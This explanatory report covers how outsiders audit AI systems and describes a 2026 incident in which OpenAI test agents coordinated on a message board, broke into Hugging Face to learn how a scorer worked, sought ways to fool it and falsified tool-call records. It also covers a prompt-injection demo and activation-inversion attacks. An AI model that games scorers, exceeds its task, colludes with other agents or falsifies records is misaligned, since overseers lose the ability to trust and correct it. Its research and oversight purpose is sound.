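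The final matrix is a small part of a large model, and an auditor can get most of the benefit of log-probabilities without exposing it. To estimate how likely a model is to give a particular dangerous answer, an auditor needs only one log-probability for each token in that answer, which is not enough to calculate the rank. The risk comes from letting a client request log-probabilities for thousands of tokens at the same position, or add biases and query again.

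### How activations disclose the user's text

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that activations generally identify the exact text that produced them. Companies have sometimes treated activations as safe to share because they look like meaningless lists of numbers.

The proof applies to transformers, the standard architecture for language models, when they read text from left to right. Their operations are smooth, so two different texts can produce identical activations only if the weights take exceptional values. Random initialisation has zero probability of producing such values, and ordinary training doesn't lead to them. The researchers also compared about 5 billion pairs of texts and found no pair with identical activations.

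They then recovered text from the activations in practice. Because the model reads from left to right, the activations at the first position depend only on the first token. An attacker runs candidate tokens through the model until one reproduces the observed activations, then does the same for the second token with the first in place. From the activations for the employee's request in the invented example, the attacker would recover "Send", then "the", then "bridge", and eventually Dana's name.

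| Model | Test texts | Recovered exactly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 100 texts of 20 tokens | 100% | 28 seconds |
| Mistral 7B, compressed | 50 texts of 10 tokens | 100% | 112 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B, compressed | 50 texts of 10 tokens | 100% | 549 seconds |

If the time per token stayed the same for longer texts, reading a 1,000-token conversation would take about 15 hours on Llama with one processor. That would be impractical for millions of conversations but practical for a single important one.

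The attack works only under demanding conditions. Nikolaou and colleagues assume that the attacker has the model's weights and the activations at every position in a known layer. Any noise in the activations must be smaller than half the distance between the two most similar candidates. In theory, the activations at the last position alone identify the whole text, but the researchers did not provide an efficient way to recover it. Their recovery tests also used short texts and models that were small by current standards.

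Keeping the weights from an evaluator may not be enough protection. An evaluator who could send any text to the developer's interface and read back the resulting activations could use the interface to test the candidates for each token. This would be slow, taking up to 50,000 queries per token, and a limit on queries would stop it.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a different method on GPT-2. It recovered 66.9% of ten-token texts exactly in its standard setting and 97.5% in its most thorough one, which took about 27.5 seconds per token. Most errors were in common words such as "the", and the method recovered the words that carried the content almost perfectly. Even a flawed reconstruction would probably reveal what a conversation was about. An attacker can also tell where the method has gone wrong.

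Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that anyone who stores or transmits these activations should have the same data-protection duties as someone handling the text, though this is their argument and not a court's ruling. If a developer removes the names from a transcript but attaches activations from the original conversation, the activations still contain the names. To remove them, the developer would have to run the redacted text through the model again and share the new activations, which may no longer show why the model acted as it did in the original conversation.

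Log-probabilities can also leak text. Nikolaou and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers trained models to reconstruct hidden prompts from log-probabilities, though the reconstructions were usually only approximate.

### What weights and gradients add

Someone with the weights can copy the model, run it without the developer's monitors and retrain it. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping the weights on the developer's servers, but gradients can still reveal some of them.

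In the 50,000-token example, the gradient of one token's raw score with respect to *h* is exactly that token's row of *W*. A client who could request this gradient for every token would have an exact copy of the final matrix after 50,000 requests, whereas Carlini and colleagues recovered it only up to an unknown transformation. Researchers have used gradients to steal small networks almost completely, but Carlini and colleagues say existing attacks of that kind don't scale to commercial language models.

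Gradients also speed up searches by indicating which changes to try. Nikolaou and colleagues took an average of 3,890 seconds to recover a text from GPT-2 by trying tokens at random, but 28 seconds using gradients. An evaluator could use gradients in a similar way to look for prompts that get past a safety filter, and so could an attacker who obtained the evaluator's account.

Gradients computed during training can reveal the training text. Słowikowski and Majewski cite several attacks that reconstruct it. A gradient calculated from a customer's conversation therefore needs as much protection as the conversation.

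Fine-tuning makes tampering easy. In Taylor and colleagues' game, training on a single example restored the performance of models that were deliberately underperforming. This suggests that someone might need very little data to bring back abilities a developer had suppressed. The danger is much smaller if the altered copy stays on the developer's servers and the developer deletes it after the test.

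### Which internals a developer could release

The following ranking is an inference from these experiments, not an established standard. It depends on both the kind of internal data and whose text produced it. An evaluator who writes a test prompt learns nothing private by recovering it from the activations, although the activations may still reveal something about the model.

| Internal | From the evaluator's own test prompts | From customers' records |
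|---|---|---|
| Result of an approved probe | Release as a score | Release as one rounded score per session |
| Log-probability of a chosen answer | Release as a score | Release only as an average over many sessions |
| Full output vectors | Controlled environment | Controlled environment |
| Activations | Controlled environment | Controlled environment, for clients entitled to read the text |
| Gradients, steering and fine-tuning | Controlled environment, with limits on queries | Not at all, unless the client may read the text and the work stays in the controlled environment |
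| Weights | Not at all; the developer's servers run the analysis | Not applicable |

A score is safe only if it is coarse. A number between 0 and 1, rounded to two decimal places, has 101 possible values, which is far too few to identify a conversation. But a precise score for every token could reveal the text, because someone with the model has only 50,000 candidate tokens to test at each position, and a number with seven decimal places could distinguish most of them. Clients also shouldn't be able to run unlimited probes of their own on the same record. A simple probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds the results, so 4,096 different probes would give the client 4,096 equations to solve for the activations.

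An evaluator who receives only coarse scores has to trust a probe that might react to something irrelevant, such as double negatives. The evaluator could check for this by testing the probe on invented texts in the controlled environment before the developer applies it to real records.

In the misdirected tender case, the evaluator might write a hundred emails with planted instructions and a hundred harmless ones with odd wording. The probe would need to detect when the model had treated a stranger's sentence as an order from its user. If it worked on these emails, the developer could run it on the firm's session and release one score, so the evaluator would not have to read the firm's mail. The score would provide evidence on a question outsiders couldn't settle about EchoLeak, whether the assistant had mistaken hidden commands for a trusted request.

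## Audit interfaces that answer questions without releasing records

In an audit interface, the client writes a question as a program, which the developer runs on its own servers. The client receives only the answer. An approved probe that returns one score for a session is a simple case of this design.

Since 2017, the nonprofit OpenMined has built software for answering questions about records without releasing them. Its main tool is PySyft, a free Python library. OpenMined works from a 2020 framework called structured transparency, in which the parties agree in advance what each will learn, and the technology stops them from learning anything else.

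### How a remote query works

Suppose the evaluator of the misdirected bridge tender suspects that other firms received the same email. The evaluator wants to know how many firms had an agent that sent a file to an address it first saw in a stranger's message.

The developer loads the relevant logs onto a server inside its own systems. It also gives the evaluator mock data, which has the same columns as the real logs but invented contents. The evaluator writes code using the mock data, checks that it runs, and submits it with an explanation of its purpose. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a version of the design in which the code also comes with explicit policies on its inputs, its outputs and the conditions under which it may run.

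The program then needs approval. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* allows for manual review or an automatic process. A developer could sensibly use both, because software can reject any program that tries to print an email address, while a person is more likely to notice one that encodes the address in an innocent-looking total.

The approved code runs where the logs are stored. Before releasing the result, the server checks it against the output rules, such as a rule that no figure may describe too small a group. A log records the query, the approvals and the result so that a later reviewer can see what the client asked and what the developer refused.

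The evaluator might learn, without reading anyone's mail, that 104 firms were affected. This kind of access right covers a very wide class of data but permits only a very narrow operation on it.

### Trials on records of real use

The best-documented trial of this kind let four outside researchers query logs of user interactions with the recommendation systems of LinkedIn and the video site Dailymotion. It was a project of the Christchurch Call, which governments and technology companies formed to act against extremist content online after a terrorist murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019. The project finished in November 2023, according to *OpenMined*, a page in the UK government's collection of AI assurance techniques.

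OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that the researchers found the top 10% of videos on Dailymotion received 75% of recommendations, while LinkedIn's algorithm spread content more evenly. They also found that Dailymotion's algorithms did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025).

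These logs were monitoring data, though they came from recommendation systems rather than chatbots or agents. Beers and Toner think the same set-up would work on a chatbot's logs, for instance to check whether it gives toxic responses.

The UK government's page on the project concludes that privacy, security and intellectual property are "no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight. Four researchers at two companies that had agreed to take part are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. Beers and Toner are also enthusiastic, and OpenMined lists their institution among PySyft's early funders and supporters. But they report that in every deployment so far, the company could refuse any question, and they suggest that legislation should require companies to answer important ones.

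A better-known study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), used two datasets to compare how people in different occupations use the chatbot. OpenAI held the messages, and an outside vendor held employment and education data, compiled from public sources, on about 130,000 of the users. The researchers combined the two in a data clean room, where two organisations can run agreed calculations across their datasets without seeing or exporting each other's records.

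A committee of six coauthors approved each query, and then the data partner reviewed the code. The partner accepted only code that returned figures for groups of at least 100 users. A group of 99 anaesthetists, for example, would have been left out of the output or merged into a wider category such as medical professionals. The vendor deleted its data when the study ended.

In a separate process, software removed personal information from the messages, and language models then classified them, for example by whether they related to paid work. Nobody on the research team read the messages. The study found that educated users and people in highly paid professions were substantially more likely to use ChatGPT for work.

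This shows that a clean room can be used to answer questions about very sensitive records, but the study was economic research, not an audit. Most of its authors worked at OpenAI, and the team that wanted the answers also gave the first approval. The sample left out banned accounts, deleted conversations, minors and everyone who had opted out of model training. Those exclusions protect users and do little harm to a study of occupations, but in a study of misuse, the banned accounts would probably be the most informative data.

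### Differential privacy in one query

A minimum group size also has the well-known weakness that two large counts can together reveal something about one person. Suppose the minimum is 100, and a regulator asks how many accounts triggered an alert and learns that 412 did. It then asks again, excluding one person's account, and the answer is 411. Both counts are far above the minimum, but the difference between them shows that this person triggered the alert. A human reviewer might notice this, unless the two questions come from different clients who later share their answers.

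Differential privacy deals with this by adding random noise to each answer. The noise must be large enough that adding or removing any one account hardly changes the probability of any result. Formally, if *D* and *D′* are two sets of records that differ by one account, and *M* is the noisy query, then for every set of possible answers *S*:

*P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)*

A smaller value of the privacy parameter, *ε*, protects people better. At *ε* = 0.5, no answer can be more than about 1.65 times as likely with a given account in the data as without it.

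Now suppose the regulator asks how many agent sessions triggered the alert. Each account counts for at most 10 sessions, and with that cap in place the true count is 1,240. One account can therefore change the count by 10 at most. The usual method draws noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. Its scale is the largest change one account can make, divided by the privacy parameter:

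*scale = 10 / 0.5 = 20*

*standard deviation = √2 × 20 ≈ 28*

About 95% of the answers will fall within 60 of the true count, so the regulator will usually see a number between 1,180 and 1,300. That is accurate enough to tell whether the alert is common. If the true count were 12, the same noise would usually give an answer between −48 and 72. More than a quarter of the answers would be negative, and the regulator would learn almost nothing from the query.

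The parameters of separate queries add up, so twenty such queries total 10. At that total, the formula allows an answer to be about 22,000 times as likely with an account as without it, which is hardly a guarantee. A client could ask the same question twenty times and average the answers, which would cut the standard deviation from 28 to about 6. The system therefore needs a privacy budget, which is a cap on each client's total. If the regulator had to fit all twenty queries into a budget of 0.5, each would get a parameter of 0.025 and the standard deviation would rise to about 566, which would make the count of 1,240 unreliable as well.

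The cap causes another problem for oversight. If one runaway agent triggered the alert in 300 sessions, the query would count only 10 of them. Raising the cap to 300 would include them all but increase the standard deviation to about 850.

In the Christchurch project, the platforms set the privacy budget and the software enforced it. This is reasonable when participation is voluntary, but a company under investigation could choose a budget so small that every answer was useless, and truthfully say it was protecting its users. Someone else would have to set the budget for such a company.

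Differential privacy suits the question about the bridge tender. If each firm counts once, the noise has a scale of 2, and a count of 104 affected firms would stand out clearly. But the evaluator can't use it to find out whether one named firm was affected, because the noise is meant to hide that. For that, the evaluator needs an exact answer and the firm's permission.

### What a secure enclave proves

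A client who receives an answer still has to trust that the developer ran the approved code. A secure enclave, which is a protected part of a processor, reduces the need for that trust. It encrypts everything it holds in memory, so even the company operating the machine can't read it. It also uses hardware attestation to give outsiders cryptographic proof of the software it is running.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains where the proof comes from. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. Before running each layer of software at startup, the enclave computes that layer's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes. The chip signs the list of hashes together with a new number chosen by the client, so nobody can reuse an old report. The client checks the manufacturer's certificate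 and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. If the source code is public and always builds into an identical file, anyone can calculate the expected hashes independently.

This lets two parties use each other's secrets. Both inspect the program, confirm that the enclave is running it, and only then send in their data. If one party wants to hide part of its code, the enclave can restrict that part to a list of approved functions that cannot send data out.

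The client must still trust the chip's manufacturer not to collude with the operator. Attackers may also learn something from the chip's power use or timing, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns. Running the same audit on chips from several manufacturers would make the result harder to fake, but it would give an attacker several chances to steal the data, since breaking one enclave is enough.

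### Enclave trials with models

The trials below used enclaves to test language models. None of them involved records from deployed systems.

| Trial | Model | Test material | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the UK's AISI, 2024 | GPT-2, in place of a private Anthropic model | Five rows of a public biology dataset, in place of private AISI data | Nvidia H100 graphics processor on Microsoft's cloud |
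| Attestable Audits, 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B, compressed | 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks | Ordinary processors on Amazon's cloud |
| Google DeepMind with AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Unreleased prompts from the Singapore institute and MLCommons, which develops benchmarks | Nvidia H100 on Google's cloud |

The 2024 pilot mainly tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation. Trask and colleagues took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everybody on one call. The computation itself ran for 1 minute and 11 seconds, and they spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the code. The researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which a developer would want to hide in a real audit.

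Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) found in *Attestable Audits* that producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in their enclave, which had no graphics processor, $2.61 on similar processors outside the enclave, and $0.12 on a graphics processor. Their design also publishes the signed test result in a public log, so a user can later check that the model answering them is the one the auditor tested. The researchers suggest that, after an accident, the operator of a self-driving car could use such a record in court to prove that the model driving the car had been correctly audited.

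Of these trials, only the Gemini pilots, which Google DeepMind (2026) announced on 27 August, protected real secrets on both sides. Google couldn't see the prompts or the model's responses, and the evaluators couldn't see the weights. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 pilot did not do this, because its model and data were public.

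Trask and colleagues, who include staff of most of the organisations involved, acknowledge the gaps. Outsiders could not inspect all of the model's software because removing Google's proprietary code would have taken too much engineering, a limit AVERI knew about and accepted. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report, so the protection against Google depended partly on trusting Google. The technical report gives no scores, so the pilots are evidence about the method and not about Gemini's safety.

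NIST plans to use OpenMined's software for AI evaluations and to draw on the results for voluntary standards. According to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), there is currently no agreed set of attestation evidence that a company could give a regulator.

### An enclave for an agent's records

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) presents the closest work to monitoring data, a prototype called CORDE for agents that run inside an enclave. Data derived from a user's messages stays in the enclave unless the software first writes an entry in a log that the user can read. The entry records exactly what is leaving, who will receive it and why.

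In a demonstration with invented data, a user told an agent a secret and later asked it for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the secret to another address without mentioning it. The agent sent the secret and replied to the user with only the opening hours. The user could discover the leak from the log and report it to the provider in general terms. A second agent, also inside the enclave, then read the stored messages and wrote a report that identified the hidden instruction but left out the secret. The log recorded this report before the provider received it.

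The log entries added only 0.44% to the time taken in a benchmark of tasks with many calls to outside services. The engineering firm could have used such a system to find out where its tender went, and the developer could have learned the cause without reading the firm's mail. However, the investigating agent reads the same planted instruction as the first agent, so it might be fooled too. CORDE also does not combine data from different users, so it could not count the other firms that received the email.

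It would also need providers to run their models in enclaves. Ansari found that none of the four large providers offered Nvidia's protected mode through its API, although Anthropic has published a paper on how such confidential processing could work.

### Records that are missing from the log

An enclave can prove that an approved query ran correctly on the records loaded into it, but not that those records were complete. If a developer loads only 900,000 of its million sessions, the client will receive a correctly signed answer about those 900,000. Beers and Toner list protection against deleted logs among the features that OpenMined might add.

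The usual proposal is a tamper-evident log, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* also recommends for agents. Each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so changing or removing an old entry breaks the chain. The operator could still rebuild the chain from that point. To expose this, an outside party keeps a recent hash as a checkpoint, which the rebuilt chain will not match.

A company might also keep two intact logs and show the client the more favorable one. CORDE guards against this by tying each agent to a single log that has its own cryptographic key, which users can check when they read their entries.

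These methods protect entries that have already been written. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) distinguishes this property, integrity, from completeness and notes that no field in a log can reveal an event that was never recorded. A signed log may also describe the wrong system. According to *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026), an operator could swap the model or disable a safety filter and still produce validly signed records.

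Zhao's remedy for missing entries is a second record that the agent does not write. In a hypothetical case, a firm claims that a person approved every external email its agent sent in March. The auditor has the agent's log, the log of the server that issues approvals, and the log of the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through. The gateway also handles emails from other senders, so its log has to show which program sent each one. If it shows an email from the agent that is missing from the agent's log, the agent's log is incomplete. A single email sent without approval disproves the firm's claim, provided the approval log is complete for that period. If that log has a gap, the auditor has to report that the email's approval is undecidable and name the missing record.

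For the bridge tender, the engineering firm's mail server could be the second record if it showed which emails the agent had sent. The developer's customers hold many such records, and an outside auditor could use them with the customers' consent. An ordinary chat conversation is harder to check, because the only other copy may be the user's.

Random sampling would make such checks practical. The auditor could pick 150 of the agent's emails at random from the gateway's records and look for each one in the developer's log. If 2% of the agent's emails were missing from the log, the auditor would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. The developer must commit to its log, for example by handing over a checkpoint, before it learns which emails the auditor has picked, because otherwise it could add the missing entries.

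### Questions that nobody thought to ask

Even with complete logs, an audit interface provides answers only to the questions evaluators think to ask. The evaluator who believed that the firm's directory listed two people called Dana would ask how often a directory search returns duplicate names, get an accurate answer, and still recommend the wrong remedy. Mock data doesn't help, because it contains only what the developer thought to imitate, which wouldn't include an attack nobody had discovered.

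A tool like Clio can suggest questions by showing clusters that nobody predicted, but it drops the smallest groups. The client could also read a small random sample of sessions in full, with the names masked, and then use queries to measure how common each problem is across all the logs. This keeps most people's records closed while giving the client some chance of finding problems it didn't expect.

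The client's chance of seeing a fault in a random sample depends on how common the fault is. If it affects 2% of sessions, a client who reads 150 of them will probably see it. If it affects one session in a thousand, the chance is about 14%, and the client would have to read about 3,000 sessions to raise it to 95%. Sampling more heavily from sessions that a monitor has flagged would help if the monitor reacts to the fault. When the client is investigating one serious incident, a random sample is likely to miss it, so somebody has to read the records of that incident.

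## Outside investigators and the logs of the Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI reading the records of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had been using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran tens of thousands of agents at once with some safeguards switched off, intending to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the internet. Some of them found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal OpenAI system, and hundreds went on to break into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that on 20 July the company connected its agents with the break-in.

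OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study how the agents had behaved, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their 91-page report appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report.

### What the investigators could read

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigated the incident with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was under contract to METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their terms in unusual detail. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the benchmark itself had contributed. OpenAI also limited the investigation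 to the period from 26 June to 13 July.

The original plan was for the investigators to spend two days on OpenAI's premises. They made three visits, because each draft of their report listed gaps in the data, which OpenAI invited them back to fill.

| Visit | Transcripts | Message-board entries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | About 150,000, then all 1.2 million late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
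| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | Evidence that most of the relevant transcripts were missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | A nearly complete set, and the discovery that agents had falsified some records |

The 1.2 million entries made up just over 70,000 messages and files, because agents had split many of the files into hundreds of pieces. The transcripts included the raw chain of thought, and OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts. Because these were test runs, the investigators did not have to read users' conversations, but the agents had posted private records from Hugging Face on the board.

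The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request each dataset. They also couldn't query the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators' access was nearly the reverse of Charnock and colleagues' Access Level 3, which gives an evaluator the model's internals but no records of use. They could reconstruct the agents' actions, but they couldn't rerun the model to see whether it would have attacked Hugging Face without the message board.

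METR took no payment. It did accept free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth about $400,000.

### How the investigators found out what was missing

OpenAI had picked the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses. This search missed most of the agents involved.

The investigators discovered this by checking the transcripts against the message board. During their second visit they drew 100 messages at random, 15 of which concerned the attack on Hugging Face. They then looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each of the 15, and found only three. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and estimated that the set of transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

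For the third visit, OpenAI supplied all of the period's ExploitGym transcripts that contained the board's address. The investigators sampled another 100 messages, traced 93 to the exact action that produced them, and identified the likely author of six more. METR concludes that the agents in this set accounted for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, because one unattributed message in 100 is compatible with a true figure of about 95%.

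Without the board, the investigators could not have measured what was missing or said how many agents took part. But the board was not a fully independent record, since it also came from OpenAI's systems. Agents had gained control of parts of those systems by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, so they could have deleted messages. The investigators thought this unlikely. They found attempts to delete messages during the period they studied, but no successful ones.

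### AI agents as readers of the logs

The investigators had six days, and most of the 1,300 transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens. OpenAI had some of the figures on length removed from the report, but if the average were three million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute would need nearly a century of full-time work to read them all.

The investigators gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, many of which directed large teams of further agents. OpenAI raised the investigators' limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and switched off the cybersecurity filters that had at first interfered with the analysis. The agents searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents, and rated each example from 1 to 5. Other agents read the highest-rated examples, along with a random selection,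 and wrote reports. The investigators then read selected passages of the original transcripts.

The investigators' agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, some of it wrong. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search of the logs for agents that had thought of alerting a human returned ten examples, of which only three to six were real. An early search for deception missed the falsified records.

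The AI readers also tended to side with the agents they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The reader's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second reader to check, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

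GPT-5.6 Sol was a particularly awkward choice for analyzing the logs, since about 5% of the agents in the incident were running on it. METR saw no sign that the model had lied in its analysis but could not rule out that it had, and worried that reading about agents colluding might encourage it to collude too. A model from another company would have been a useful check, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system process its models' raw reasoning.

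The investigators believe that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but nobody had that much time, and the realistic alternative was to read a tiny sample. A modest error rate does little harm to the counts in the report, but it could hide a rare event. If one agent in 1,300 had made a serious attempt to deceive OpenAI's staff, a careless reader could have missed it, and the investigators would probably not have known to look.

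### Findings that depended on the transcripts

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack or in preparing it. The second number came from searching the transcripts. The messages alone would have been a poor guide, because they were full of private abbreviations that were hard to understand without knowing what the writer had been doing. One word that appeared all over the board was the name of an agent, but until their third visit the investigators thought it referred to a phase of a project.

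The transcripts were most useful for understanding why the agents acted as they did. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answers anyway. They did not submit them because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool the scorer.

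METR concludes that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and that the agents seemed to want information about how the scorer worked more than they wanted answers. AI readers examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. Of these, 97 had expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. These percentages are rough, because the investigators had no time to check the AI readers' labels closely and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Stronger evidence that the agents were more interested in the scorer is that many of them already had the answers.

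OpenAI hadn't set up a scorer that read transcripts, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting what they had. Someone who saw only the agents' actions would have seen them download private files about a test they were taking, and would reasonably have concluded that they were stealing the answers. A summary saying that the agents "searched Hugging Face for material related to the test" would have been accurate but would have given readers the same wrong idea.

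The reasoning also showed that agents often knew the attack was outside their task. One declined to take part because it considered the activity malicious. A few considered telling a human, but none did. When agents discussed hiding what they had done, they almost always meant hiding it from automated checks, and very rarely from people. An investigator would need the raw text of the reasoning to establish any of this.

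The investigators also found that agents had tampered with the evidence. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, an agent had made the record of a tool call differ from what had happened. All the cases they found were small and obvious tests. The agents' reasoning helped the investigators here, because agents described the tests as they ran them and showed no sign of trying to falsify the reasoning as well. An overseer who has only the tool-call log should not assume that it is accurate.

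### What OpenAI could remove

The investigators had the right to describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact anything else that wasn't already public. Their private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed various quantities and details of how it had trained and used the internal model.

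According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the report says otherwise. This is useful because readers can't judge the importance of a passage they can't see, but it relies on the investigators being willing to complain. They write that concern about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in affected some of their decisions during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. They also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments on the drafts.

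Reading on the premises also had a drawback, because the investigators did much of their writing elsewhere, without access to the data. In one episode, agents pressed another agent to ruin its own chances for the benefit of the group. Its reasoning suggests that it agreed, but the investigators added this episode after leaving and could not confirm that the agent followed through.

The limits on scope probably mattered more than the redactions. Before the agreement, METR had said that a full investigation would examine, among other things, whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months. OpenAI's agreement with the investigators excluded both subjects, as well as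 the company's safeguards, its handling of the incident and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

A commenter on a LessWrong copy of the report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called these terms "extremely restrictive". The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, and suggested compelling companies to accept this after sufficiently serious incidents. However, OpenAI gave the investigators considerably more data and time than it had first agreed to, during an emergency, and neither report mentions a legal duty to do so.

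### Where the two reports differ

The reports broadly agree. Both attribute most of the activity to the internal research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, and both treat the impossible tasks as a major cause. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Both reports found little sign of attempts to deceive people.

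This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate inquiries would be. The investigators used data that OpenAI had collected, and OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 July that their assessment would inform its own report.

OpenAI gives a simpler account of the agents' motive. It says they "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online" and attacked Hugging Face to find or steal solutions. A developer who accepted this explanation might concentrate on keeping test answers out of reach. But if METR is right, agents may break into other companies' systems to learn how their own work is checked, even when they already have the answers, so hiding the answers wouldn't stop them.

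The reports also appear to conflict over tampering. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. METR says that agents altered outputs in the transcripts it was given. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use a different record from those transcripts, or if OpenAI meant only attempts to change entries after the event, which METR also thinks failed. The investigators could not settle this because they didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and checking its claims was outside their scope.

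OpenAI's report covers much that the investigators couldn't examine, including some findings unfavourable to the company. It says that staff linked suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, and advised that there was no need to stop the test. It also says that reviews of past training showed unauthorised probing of systems becoming more common as training went on. But it reports that, in preliminary experiments, the set-up OpenAI uses in its products cut the agents' tendency to break into systems more than a hundredfold. Nobody outside the company has published a check of that figure. METR thinks the product's cybersecurity filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it didn't test the filters.

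### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

The investigators spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers, partly to find out how the company had put the datasets together. An OpenAI researcher also helped them examine nearly 19 million further entries from the same system to make sure they contained no more messages.

On 1 October, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three people for breaking its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to a statement quoted in Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* adds that the alleged violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The Wall Street Journal named the three as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, all of whom worked on safety or alignment.

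Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood during the investigation. When the Journal broke the story, it did not link the dismissals to that work, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. Korbak later wrote that talking to METR was his job, that OpenAI had told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, and that he had received no further details, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

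By 9 October the three had published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They wrote that Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni wrote separately that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In the letter, the three said they feared that the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged staff from speaking freely about safety. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

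OpenAI disputes this account. It says that the three broke clear policies, that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that its work requires a high degree of trust. It responded to the letter with an internal memo and a public statement (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It has not said publicly what information the three mishandled.

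Without that detail, an outsider can't tell who is right. A company may have good reason to dismiss an employee who gives an evaluator secrets the evaluator didn't need, even if talking to the evaluator was part of the job. But Korbak may have said only what a useful answer required. Other employees are in much the same position as outsiders unless OpenAI has told them more in private. They know that a colleague whose job was to talk to investigators lost it, by his account, because of how he did so, but they can't learn from the public statements where he went wrong.

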